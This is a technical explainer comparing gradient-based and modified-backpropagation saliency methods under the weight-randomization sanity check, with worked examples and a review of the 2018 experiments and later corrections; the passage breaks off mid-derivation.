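# Do gradient-based attribution methods respond more to weight changes than modified backpropagation methods?

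## The two families of methods and the test by randomized weights

An attribution method scores every feature of a single input to a trained neural network. If the input is a photograph, the features are its pixels, and the scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. A high score marks a pixel that mattered to one chosen output of the network, such as the output for "dog". People use these maps to look for faults in a model or clues in the data. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) mention one project that used them to improve a classifier of whale sounds and another that used them to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

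Nobody has the correct map to compare the result with. A map may look convincing because it traces the outline of the dog, but an edge detector does that without any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no correct map, in which the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers and the map is computed again. The randomized network can no longer recognise a dog, so if the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network had learned.

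Attribution methods perform quite differently on the randomized-weights test, and the usual explanation is how they propagate from the output back to the pixels. Gradient methods use the true derivative of the output, while modified backpropagation methods replace the chain rule with another backward rule.

### The network and its gradient

Most networks in this literature consist of layers that form weighted sums of the incoming values and then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With $x$ for the input, $W_l$ for the weights of layer $l$ and $b_l$ for its biases (constants added to the sums), the network is

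$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = \max(0,\; W_l h_{l-1} + b_l).$$

Convolutional layers slide a small filter across an image. They fit the same formula because a convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights recur. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one number per class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. An attribution method usually starts from the logit of one class, written $S(x)$.

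The derivative of $S$ with respect to the pixels comes from backpropagation, a pass through the network in reverse. If $r_l$ is the derivative with respect to the values in layer $l$, one backward step is

$$r_{l-1} = W_l^{\top} M_l\, r_l ,$$

where $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that was active on the forward pass and a 0 for every unit that the ReLU had switched off. The pass begins in the last hidden layer with the output weights of the chosen class and ends at the pixels with $r_0 = \partial S/\partial x$. Most of what separates the two families happens in this one line.

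### Methods that use the true gradient

The plain gradient is the simplest map:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the logit rises or falls when a pixel changes slightly. Many implementations display only its absolute value, which hides whether the logit rises or falls.

Plain gradients look noisy. SmoothGrad computes them for $N$ copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise $g_n$, and averages the results:

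$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S(x+g_n)}{\partial x}.$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this signed average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. Some versions of SmoothGrad average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any such blurred network.

Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel:

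$$E_{\text{G×I}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the attribution measures. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for someone with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient×Input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both results are correct, but they rank the two investments in opposite order.

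A gradient can also be zero at a feature that plainly mattered. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is Gradient×Input, although the input has lifted the output by a full unit. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often an all-zero input, to the actual input:

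$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}(x_t)\, dt , \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x .$$

The point $x_t$ lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. For the function above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores of Integrated Gradients add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

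### Methods with another backward rule

The oldest of these methods, deconvolution, had a different purpose at first. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image excites a given unit deep inside a network. They ran the layers in reverse with the same filters transposed, and put each value that had passed through a max-pooling step (which keeps only the largest value in a small region) back where the maximum had been. At every ReLU they rectified the signal on its way down. Their reason was that the forward values are never negative, so the reconstructed ones should not be either. In the notation above,

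$$r_{l-1} = W_l^{\top}\,[r_l]^{+},$$

where $[\cdot]^{+}$ sets negative entries to zero. The mask $M_l$ has gone: a unit that was silent on the forward pass can still transmit a signal backward.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built networks without max-pooling and introduced guided backpropagation as a variant of deconvolution that suits a wider range of networks. It keeps the gradient's mask and adds the rectification:

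$$r_{l-1} = W_l^{\top} M_l\,[r_l]^{+}.$$

In guided backpropagation, a signal passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the incoming signal is positive. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) calls the second condition "guidance" and credits it with sharper pictures. However, this condition also removes evidence against the class at every ReLU. In the true gradient, a path with a negative weight would cancel part of a positive path's score, but guided backpropagation removes the negative signal before the two can be added.

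Layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP, starts from the value of the logit where the gradient starts from its derivative. It treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out backward, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. If $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, the contribution is $z_{ji} = w_{ji} h_i$. The basic rule, LRP-0 (LRP-z in some papers), is

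$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_k z_{jk}}\, R_j .$$

When positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the shares explode. LRP-ε adds a small constant with the sign of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_k z_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(\sum_k z_{jk}\right)}\, R_j .$$

The αβ rule splits the contributions into their positive parts $z^{+}$ and negative parts $z^{-}$ and weights them separately:

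$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{z_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{jk}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ji}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{jk}^{-}} \right) R_j , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \alpha \ge 1 .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the negative part and gives the z+ rule, also called LRP-α1β0, which propagates relevance only along positive contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose rules are derived from a Taylor expansion, gives the same z+ rule for any layer that follows a ReLU.

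DeepLIFT also shares out a quantity layer by layer, but the quantity is a difference. The method runs the network on the input and on a baseline $\bar{x}$, and starts the backward pass from $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$. With $\bar{z}_{ji}$ for the contributions under the baseline, its standard form (the Rescale rule) is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}-\bar{z}_{ji}}{\sum_k (z_{jk}-\bar{z}_{jk})}\, R_j .$$

A second variant, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative differences separately at the ReLUs.

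### Why the border is not sharp

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same map as Gradient×Input, although its rule does not look like a derivative. The proof works backward through the layers. Suppose that the relevance of unit $j$ equals its value times its gradient, $R_j = h_j \cdot \partial S/\partial h_j$, as it does for the logit, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. If unit $j$ is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so $h_j = \sum_k z_{jk}$. This is the denominator in the LRP-0 rule, so the two cancel, and unit $i$ receives $w_{ji} h_i \cdot \partial S/\partial h_j$ from unit $j$. If unit $j$ is inactive, its relevance is zero and unit $i$ receives nothing from it. Summing over all $j$ gives $h_i \cdot \partial S/\partial h_i$, the same form one layer down, and at the pixels this is $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$.

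Ancona and colleagues prove the equality for LRP-ε with a negligible ε. Their version keeps the bias in the denominator, where it absorbs part of the relevance, and the equality then holds even in networks with biases. If the rule leaves the bias out, the network must have none. They also show that, without biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as the other two methods. They write each method as backpropagation with a substitute for the slope of the nonlinearity $f$ at the weighted sum $z$. LRP-ε uses the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the true slope. A sigmoid equals one half at zero, so the ratio grows without bound in magnitude as $z$ approaches zero, and in their experiments LRP-ε gave no meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

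Results about "LRP" therefore mean little unless we know which LRP rule was used. Sixt and colleagues, who wrote the most sustained critique of modified backpropagation, count LRP-0 as a gradient method and exclude it from their critique.

Guided backpropagation causes the reverse confusion, because reviewers often classify it as a gradient method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, place it with deconvolution among the "vanilla gradients", though they call both "a variant of gradients". Nielsen and colleagues also list the two as gradient methods and put LRP and DeepLIFT in a separate group, "attribution propagation". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) puts plain backpropagation in a class named after deconvolution. These groupings are partly reasonable, since the three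 methods differ only in how they handle ReLUs. But guided backpropagation and deconvolution change the backward pass there, so they no longer compute the derivative of the logit. A reader who sees the claim "gradient-based methods fail the randomization check" therefore needs to know whether the writer counts guided backpropagation among them.

### Two pixels, worked by hand

A small network shows what the altered rules do. Its input is two pixels, both equal to 1, and it has two hidden ReLU units without biases. One computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and the other $x_1 + 2x_2$, so both have the value 3. With output weights (2, −1), the logit is 2·3 − 3 = 3. Swapping the output weights to (−1, 2) leaves the logit at 3.

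The swap changes which pixel produces that 3. When both hidden units are active, the original network computes $2(2x_1+x_2) - (x_1+2x_2) = 3x_1$, so the second pixel cancels. After the swap, the logit is $3x_2$ and the first pixel cancels instead. A map that reflects what the output depends on should move all its attribution from the first pixel to the second.

Swapping the weights changes the gradient. Before the swap, backpropagation multiplies the output weights (2, −1) by the first-layer weights, which gives a gradient of 2·(2, 1) − 1·(1, 2) = (3, 0). After the swap, the gradient is (0, 3).

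Guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero before it reaches the first layer, leaving 2·(2, 1) = (4, 2). After the swap, it gives (2, 4). In both cases, the pixel that the logit does not depend on still receives half the score of the other pixel.

The z+ rule starts with a relevance of 3. Only the hidden unit with the positive output weight contributes positively, so it receives all 3, which the rule divides between the pixels in the ratio 2 to 1. The map is therefore (2, 1), and it becomes (1, 2) after the swap. LRP-0 gives the hidden units relevances of 6 and −3. It divides these between the pixels as (4, 2) and (−1, −2), which add up to (3, 0), as the equivalence with Gradient×Input requires.

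The similarity measure used here is the cosine of the angle between two maps. It is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Method | Output weights (2, −1) | Output weights (−1, 2) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients with zero baseline | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 0 |
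| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 0.8 |
| z+ rule | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |

The αβ map sums to 6, while the logit is 3, because the first layer has no negative contributions to offset the factor of 2. It still keeps the negative relevance and therefore the cancellation. Two layers are too few to show whether the cancellation still works in a deep network.

The gap in the table comes entirely from the negative output weight. With output weights (2, 1), the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and the z+ rule all return (5, 4). Every guided map of this network is a sum of (2, 1) and (1, 2) with no negative coefficients, so it points between those two directions, whose cosine is 0.8. Changing the output weights therefore cannot bring the cosine between two guided maps below 0.8, unless both weights are negative or zero, which makes the map blank. A lower cosine would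 require a change in the first-layer weights.

### The parameter randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with several versions. In full randomization, they re-initialize all the weights at once and compare the new map with the original map for the same image. In cascading randomization, they re-initialize the layers one at a time, starting nearest the output and leaving each randomized layer random, and compute a new map at every step. The swap in the two-pixel example corresponds to the first step of a cascade. By the last step the whole network is random, as in full randomization.

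To isolate the influence of a single layer, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, because in a cascade all the layers above a given layer are already random. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one. In a large network, one step may randomize a block of several layers, including its biases and normalization variables as well as its weights.

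They compared the maps using four measures of similarity. They first rescaled each map to the range from −1 to 1, so that a map would not count as changed if it only became stronger or weaker overall.

Two of the measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The signed version ranks the scores from most negative to most positive. The absolute version drops the signs first, so a pixel with a large negative score ranks high. The two versions can give opposite results. If the output weights in the example change from (2, −1) to (−2, 1), the gradient changes from (3, 0) to (−3, 0), so the signed correlation is −1 and the absolute correlation is 1.

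The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps as pictures, patch by patch, here in windows five pixels wide. Identical pictures score 1. The remaining measure summarizes each map by histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges within cells of 16 by 16 pixels, and then correlates the two summaries. (These "gradients" are changes of brightness across a picture, not derivatives of the network.) Adebayo and colleagues applied SSIM and the histograms only to maps of natural photographs, which suit both measures better than the simple shapes of handwritten digits do.

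They compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with Gaussian noise to see how unrelated maps score. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Pairs of noise maps also scored close to zero, except that two maps of uniform noise reached 0.078 on the histograms. A similarity of, say, 0.4 after randomization is therefore a real resemblance, but this comparison doesn't show where it comes from. One possible source is the shared input image.

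A method passes the test when its map changes substantially after the weights are randomized. This is what "pass" means in the summary table of Sarpong and Commey, for example. High similarity between the maps before and after randomization therefore counts against a method, and a method that is "more sensitive to the weights" passes more clearly. Passing is a matter of degree, and it is only a minimum requirement, because a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass.

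*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) ran the first large version of the test. Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomized and guided backpropagation did not, which is the source of the common belief that gradient methods respond more to the weights. Other researchers have claimed the opposite, that gradient methods fail more often. The findings were already mixed in 2018. *Sanity Checks* shares four of its six authors with another paper from that year, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, and the plain gradient is a local explanation method. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

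Whether either claim is true depends on which weights the test replaces and how it compares the maps. The two-pixel example shows that the choice of comparison matters. When the output weights were swapped, the gradient map changed from (3, 0) to (0, 3) and the guided backpropagation map changed from (4, 2) to (2, 4). By cosine similarity, the gradient changed completely (0) and guided backpropagation changed only a little (0.8). By signed rank correlation, both methods score −1 because the order of the pixels reversed in both maps.

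## The 2018 experiments: plain gradients change, guided backpropagation does not

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter randomization test on networks of very different sizes. For photographs they mainly used Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 classes. Their copy was publicly available, and its top five predictions included the right class for 93.9% of test images. They ran the cascade in 17 steps, one for each block of layers.

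The smaller networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). One had two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by max pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Its test accuracy was 99.2%. The new random weights for this network had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It had layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and reached 98.7% on the digits.

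Besides the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, the comparison included two methods that fit neither family neatly. GradCAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Each filter $k$ in that layer outputs a small grid of values, its feature map $A^k$. GradCAM averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map and uses the averages as weights in a sum:

$$E_{\text{GC}}(x) = \Big[\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big]^{+}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

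where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The result is a coarse blob over part of the image. Guided GradCAM adds fine detail by multiplying this blob, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map.

### What happened to the maps

On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation between the original and new plain gradient maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top blocks were randomized. The correlations for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input fell in the same way, but their maps stayed similar to the originals on measures that ignore sign.

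Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, by contrast, showed "no change regardless of model degradation" on any network or dataset, whether Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers in a cascade or one at a time. They also tested an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network was practically indistinguishable from that of a completely random one.

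Guided GradCAM fails because it multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. If the guided backpropagation map stays the same, a change in the GradCAM map can only brighten or dim parts of a picture whose outlines are already fixed.

GradCAM counts as a pass in the paper, but a less clear one than the gradient. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, and the three methods scored highest in the chart. A plausible reason is that GradCAM maps are smooth. Two such maps are both flat in most five-by-five-pixel windows, so their SSIM is high there even if they highlight different places.

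Adebayo and colleagues list only gradients and GradCAM as passing their tests. They don't say separately whether SmoothGrad passes when weights are randomized, but they show that it equals the plain gradient in a linear model, where the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input. SmoothGrad's clearest result comes from the test on shuffled labels, described below.

### A bug in the guided backpropagation results

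Two years later, Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They explain in a footnote that they had confirmed a bug in the 2018 code, which kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. The original claim that these maps never change is therefore wrong, at least for the early layers.

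The footnote is about the Inception v3 cascade. The X-ray example also compares a trained network with a completely random one, so it is equally doubtful if the same code produced it.

The 2018 result still holds for the upper part of the cascade. Sixt and colleagues used an independent software package and VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. When they randomized the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, the guided backpropagation maps still did not change.

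Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already examined in more detail which layers matter. They loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 from the input up to a chosen layer and left everything above it random, which amounts to a cascade stopped at that layer. Once the trained part reached the fifth and last group of convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. With fewer trained layers, the map changed and showed more of the background.

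They also randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained. Randomizing the first layer blurred the map. Randomizing a layer in the third group left the map sharp but full of background, and randomizing one in the fifth group left it sharp and free of background. These results were judged by eye on a few photographs, but they contradict the 2018 claim that no layer matters and agree with the correction by Sixt and colleagues. Guided backpropagation depends on the early convolutional layers and hardly at all on the late ones.

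### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested shuffling the labels of the training images instead of randomizing the weights, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They trained a new network on the shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of the training images right, which a large enough network can do by memorizing the labels. Its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.

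They use CT scans to illustrate the purpose of the test. If the map of a scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, the map could not have explained how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

This test used the small networks, with images of digits and clothes. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. GradCAM's maps also changed and broke into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, so the bug had not kept them from changing here, but the method still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only this map could mistake it for a sensible explanation from a working classifier.

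The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. An MNIST image is blank apart from the digit's strokes, so even a network that has memorized wrong labels must use the strokes to tell the images apart. An accurate attribution method would therefore produce some overlap between the two maps. The test is more informative about the methods whose maps changed, because those maps clearly depend on what the network learned from the labels.

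### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no network, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the attribution maps of Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar. Guided backpropagation and its variants were closest to the edge detector by SSIM, and they also changed least under randomization.

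In another comparison, they multiplied a photograph by the output of the edge detector, which blanks out everything except the edges, and computed the maps again. The guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps looked much like those for the full photograph, so they depend mostly on the edges.

A map full of edges does not by itself show that a method has failed, however. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that slides one filter of three by three weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output at position $(i,j)$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The true gradient at a pixel away from the border is

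$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}.$$

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on the filter weights and on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In an even region such as a clear sky, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too. The plain gradient therefore also shows the outline, and would show it even with a random filter. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure produces edges in some maps, and tentatively suggest that the same happens in networks with many layers.

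Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison with a very simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The guided backpropagation maps of a trained VGG-16 resembled the detector's output at first glance, but they lacked some background edges that the detector marked. This fits the layer experiments, in which the trained convolutional layers removed the background.

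### An earlier finding about the choice of neuron

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi had studied a closely related problem in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They asked which of two kinds of input to the backward pass determines the picture. One is the choice of the unit to explain, such as the logit for "dog". The other is information stored during the forward pass, namely the ReLU masks and the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers.

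Mahendran and Vedaldi compared deconvolution, the plain gradient and a combination of the two, which they called DeSaliNet. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) identifies DeSaliNet as a reinvention of guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the stored information from one image fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting pictures were nearly the same, particularly when the pass began deep in the network.

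The stored masks and positions contain much of the information in the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output with the help of the masks, the positions, or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with positions alone and 46% lower than with masks alone.

They also tested eight ways to run a network backward. The pictures showed clear image edges only if the backward pass rectified the signal at the ReLUs, a step that guided backpropagation and deconvolution add to the gradient.

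### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this in random networks. They claim that guided backpropagation recovers all or part of the input image, and that this recovery has little to do with the network's decision.

Their basic network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and one fully connected layer that outputs the logits. Let $y_j$ be the patch of the image at position $j$, written as a list of $p$ numbers, and $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, also $p$ numbers long. If $v_{ij}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at position $j$ to the chosen logit, then

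$$S(x) = \sum_j \sum_i v_{ij}\,[\,w_i^{\top} y_j\,]^{+}.$$

Every $w$ and $v$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Guided backpropagation gives the map

$$E_{\text{GBP}}(x) = \sum_j D_j^{\top} \sum_i\, [v_{ij}]^{+}\; \mathbb{1}(w_i^{\top} y_j > 0)\; w_i ,$$

where $D_j^{\top}$ puts a patch back in its place in the image and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the filter was active there and 0 otherwise. In words, the map at each position is a sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight if that weight is positive.

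If there are many filters, the sum over $i$ is close to $N$ times the expected value of a single term. Because the $v$'s and the $w$'s are independent, this expected value is a product of two averages, which we can compute separately.

The first is the average of the rectified output weights. Half of the weights are negative and become zero, while the positive half remains, so the average is positive:

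$$\mathbb{E}\big[v^{+}\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,c .$$

The second is the average of the active filters. A random filter points in every direction with equal probability, but it is active only if it points to the same side as the patch. Split such a filter into a component along the patch and a component at right angles to it. The right-angled component is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The component along the patch is always positive and does not cancel. The average is therefore

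$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(w^{\top} y_j>0)\,w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert} .$$

For a patch of two pixels with values (3, 4), whose length is 5, the average active filter is about $0.4c \cdot (0.6,\, 0.8)$. Although the filters are random, the ones that respond to the patch add up to a scaled copy of it. New random filters give the same average, so randomizing again doesn't remove the copy.

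Combining the two averages and putting the patches back gives

$$E_{\text{GBP}}(x) \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi} \sum_j D_j^{\top} \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert} .$$

With a filter that moves one pixel at a time, every pixel lies in about $p$ overlapping patches. If all patches also have the same length $\lVert y_j\rVert$, the sum is proportional to the image $x$. The sum does not depend on which logit is chosen, because every logit's output weights come from the same distribution.

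The plain gradient differs from guided backpropagation only in the first average. It keeps the negative output weights, so the average is $\mathbb{E}[v] = 0$ and the copy of the image cancels. The remaining random variation grows with $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the copy in the guided map grows with $N$. Nie and colleagues show that the gradient map is approximately Gaussian noise. Its variance still depends slightly on the image, but the effect is negligible in an image of normal size.

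Without max-pooling, deconvolution fails to copy the image for a different reason. It rectifies the output weights but has no mask, so active and inactive filters all enter the second average, which is then zero. Max-pooling roughly substitutes for the missing mask because it passes the signal back only to the largest value in each small region, which nearly always belongs to an active unit. The substitution is never exact, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the texture-like pattern in deconvolution maps.

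### What the argument assumes

The result requires independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, many filters, small patches, and patches of equal length. It does not account for the border of the image, where fewer patches overlap.

The equal-length assumption is false for a photograph with dark and bright regions. Without it, the formula multiplies each pixel by the sum of $1/\lVert y_j\rVert$ over the patches that contain that pixel. The resulting map is the image with bright regions darkened and dark ones brightened, and it is still recognisable.

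Patch size matters more because the number of filters required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $p$. For 3×3-pixel filters in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer takes the whole image as one patch, so $p$ is 150,528 for a 224×224-pixel colour image, and the argument then requires far more hidden units than anyone uses.

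Their experiments support this. With 256 random filters of 7×7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and deconvolution produced noise. Deconvolution also produced a recognisable picture once they added max-pooling. In a fully connected network with 4,096 random hidden units, all three methods produced noise. On an image reduced to 64×64 pixels, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

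For deeper random networks, they argue that the backpropagated signal reaching the first convolutional layer is approximately Gaussian with mean zero, like the output weights in the small network. The argument requires wide layers, where a single weight barely affects whether a unit is active. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and deconvolution reproduced the photograph's fine details, while the gradient produced noise.

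Part of the argument holds at any depth and does not require Gaussian weights. As in the two-pixel example, a guided map is always a weighted sum of active first-layer filters, with no negative coefficients. If the first layer has no biases, each active filter has a positive dot product with its patch of the image. The whole map's dot product with the image is therefore positive, or zero if the map is blank, whatever the weights in the later layers.

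### From random networks to trained ones

The theory is much less precise for trained weights, which are not independent Gaussian draws. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters respond only to certain patterns, so many patches activate nothing and disappear from the map, and guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The randomization test starts from a trained network, so by this account the map should change from a partial to a full copy of the image as the early layers become random. The 2018 maps stayed constant, contrary to this prediction, because of the bug.

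They also need to explain why the partial copy is the same for every class. They compared the weights leading into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found that the histograms were nearly the same, and inferred that the backward signal from any unit in that layer gives nearly the same picture. This inference is weak because a histogram records how many weights have each value but not which input each weight belongs to, so two units with identical histograms can respond to quite different patterns.

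The experiments support the conclusion better than this step does. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two logits at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. This is also a small test of sensitivity to weights, because choosing another logit has the same effect as replacing the first one's output weights, as in the two-pixel example, except that the replacement weights are trained.

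They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. A method that copies the image should produce nearly the same map here, since the image had hardly changed.

These results for the plain gradient conflict with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little difference between units for all three methods. Nie and colleagues nevertheless cite them as observing that the gradient is sensitive to the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues calculated the distance pixel by pixel. Two noisy gradient maps can look alike if the noise is concentrated on the same object, but the distance between them is still large if their individual pixel values differ.

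## Integrated Gradients: the verdict depends on signs and on the input factor

The claim that gradient methods fail the randomization test appeared at about the same time as the claim that they pass it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that maps from untrained networks look like those from trained networks and also score as similar to them.

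They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which replaces SmoothGrad's mean with the variance. They used Inception v3 for photographs and two smaller networks for MNIST digits. One of the smaller networks was convolutional and the other fully connected, each with three hidden layers. They randomized the layers in a cascade and one at a time, and compared the maps by rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset. They took the absolute value of every score before ranking the pixels.

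On Inception v3, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change. This result is open to the same doubt as the later result that a bug affected. For Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, the correlation fell at first and then held steady while the middle blocks were randomized. The plain gradient changed more than any other method once randomization approached the early layers. The workshop results therefore already favoured the plain gradient, although the abstract's claim was about local explanations in general.

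Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the maps depend mainly on $g(x;\gamma)$, the output of the early layers, and hardly on $\theta$, the parameters of the rest of the network, $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$. They thought the early layers could be random too, because a convolutional architecture captures the structure of an image even without training. They cited an earlier finding that features from a random network with the same architecture as their MNIST network are enough to classify the digits with a 2% error rate.

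### Shared zeros and lost signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) gave a simpler explanation in *A Note About*, their reply to the workshop paper. Both helped invent Integrated Gradients, and they discussed only that method and only MNIST. They said they were showing only that the workshop experiments had not established that the method is untrustworthy, not that it is trustworthy.

They first objected to the black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel scores zero in every network, trained or not. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. All these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both absolute-value maps, and Spearman's correlation counts this as agreement.

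A short calculation shows how large the effect is. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and let the absolute scores of the other pixels be unrelated. If we express ranks as fractions of the number of pixels, the split into zero and nonzero pixels contributes $p(1-p)/4$ to the variance of the ranks, and both maps have this part in common. The unrelated scores contribute another $(1-p)^3/12$, which the maps do not share. The correlation in a large image is therefore

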